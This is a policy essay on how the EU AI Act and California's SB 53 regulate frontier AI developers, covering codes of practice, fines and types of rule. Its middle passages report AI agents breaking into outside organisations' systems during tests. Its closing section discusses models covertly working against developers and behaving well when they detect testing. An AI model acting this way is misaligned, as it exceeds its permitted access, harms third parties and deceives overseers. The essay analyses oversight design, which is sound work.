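The EU's AI Act combines legal duties with voluntary documents on how to meet them, an arrangement often called co-regulation. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

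The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with industry and civil society and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a company that signs commits to writing a framework, applying it to each covered model and sending the results to the Commission's AI Office. The company can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties.

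Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. A company that signs but then ignores the code gets no benefit from signing.

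The code is also stricter than SB 53 about some incidents. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Harmonised standards give stronger protection. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, if the Commission listed EN 18286, the standard on quality management, a firm that sells hiring software and follows the standard would not have to prove from scratch that its quality management is adequate. A regulator could still show that the firm had not followed the standard, and the presumption would not apply to requirements the standard does not cover, such as risk management.

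Because general-purpose models still have no harmonised standard, their developers have to rely on the code or on their own evidence.

Hadfield and Clark see a "democratic deficit" in leaving such documents to industry, because they involve many choices about values. Deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for a useful product is political, but the European draft on risk management leaves that decision to each provider. EU lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves, at least for harms they know how to measure.

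### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

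The AI Office has used its power to demand information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that it had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that both had already handed over documents which the AI Office considered insufficient. A legally binding request is a clear improvement on a voluntary one because the company can no longer decide alone how much to share.

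Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

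Its legal case is uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the summer's incidents, which happened in tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading of the Act, because they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. But they do not bind the courts, which would have the final say.

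If the exemption covers these tests, the EU may be unable to apply its penalty, which is much stronger than California's, to the most worrying events of 2026. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but its penalties are small and its threshold for reporting incidents is high. Amending either law would probably be easier than writing a new one.

### Choosing a type of rule

A lawmaker who wants to go beyond voluntary process can require disclosure, require planning, or set an outcome rule. Coglianese and Lazer offer two tests that help with the choice. Can the regulator measure the outcome it cares about? And are the firms similar enough for one method to suit them all? Their reasoning leads to this table:

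| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can measure the outcome | An outcome rule, or prescribed methods | An outcome rule |
| Regulator cannot measure the outcome | Prescribed methods | Required planning |

A regulator that can measure results can let each firm decide how to achieve them. Otherwise it has to control what firms do, and requiring the same steps from every firm works only if the firms are alike. If they differ, the remaining option is to require each one to plan for its own risks.

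Coglianese and Crum put AI in that last group. They compare required planning to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person keeps control. They are probably right about AI in general, since a medical scanner and a hiring tool need quite different safeguards.

Their argument is weaker for frontier laboratories. Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable models, and much of their work is similar, including running agents in closed test environments. Lawmakers could therefore let an agency prescribe some methods directly and update them as they become outdated, starting with the network limits and shutdown controls in the October 2026 practices.

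Disclosure is not in the table, but it suits lawmakers who don't yet know enough to choose among the options there. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But disclosure helps only if someone can understand the published material and act on it.

#### A risk that regulators can measure

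An outcome rule would make a developer pay a penalty and cover the victim's losses if its agent entered an outside system without permission, regardless of the developer's paperwork. Such a rule is practical for break-ins that happen during tests because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI did. Investigators can also stage escape attempts and count how many the developer's controls stop.

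The size of the penalty matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better barrier costs $10 million a year and prevents four break-ins, of which outsiders would detect two. Without the barrier, a company saves $10 million and pays two penalties. A company that cared only about these costs would not buy the barrier unless each penalty exceeded $5 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, it would be $8 million better off without the barrier.

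Heavy penalties could also discourage a company from searching its own records for break-ins. The law should therefore set much lower penalties for incidents that the developer reports promptly than for those that a victim or an investigator finds.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets could work here. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete, which should encourage them to invent better monitoring technology. The government would check their results and could withdraw a licence.

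In this case the government might set a maximum number of break-ins per million agent runs. A developer would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, just as factories in Gujarat benefited from lenient auditors. But a lenient regulator's clients would have more break-ins, and the regulator could lose its licence. The government would need enough outside evidence to catch regulators that under-reported break-ins. With so few developers, each regulator would also depend heavily on one or two clients.

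#### A risk that they cannot

A model might secretly work against its developer and eventually help cause a catastrophe. Nobody can count such events in advance, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. An outcome rule banning catastrophes would be easy to write, but the state could enforce it only after the harm had occurred.

Coglianese and Lazer's tests favor requiring developers to plan, with some prescribed methods where laboratories work alike. Each developer would have to assess this risk, explain what would make it stop, and follow its plan. SB 53 already requires something like this, but it does not let an official reject a plan as inadequate. For this risk, that power is probably the most important addition. Disclosure alone is not enough, because companies have good reasons to redact much of the evidence and few readers could judge the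 rest.

A regulatory market would struggle here. If the government cannot measure the outcome, it cannot tell a good private regulator from a lenient one, and developers would have every reason to choose the lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not work in all circumstances. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.)

Medical devices show what can go wrong when a private body checks only the process. The French company PIP spent years selling women around the world breast implants filled with industrial silicone, until inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm with government authority to certify devices, had repeatedly approved PIP's quality system. PIP had hidden the silicone from its auditors, and European rules did not generally require them to test the implants or make unannounced visits.

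A law on covert misbehaviour by AI models should require both. Evaluators would test the models themselves, arrive unannounced and have access to internal records. A public agency would assign and pay them. The agency would also need some technical staff to repeat part of the evaluators' work, because it could not judge the evaluators by how many catastrophes occurred.
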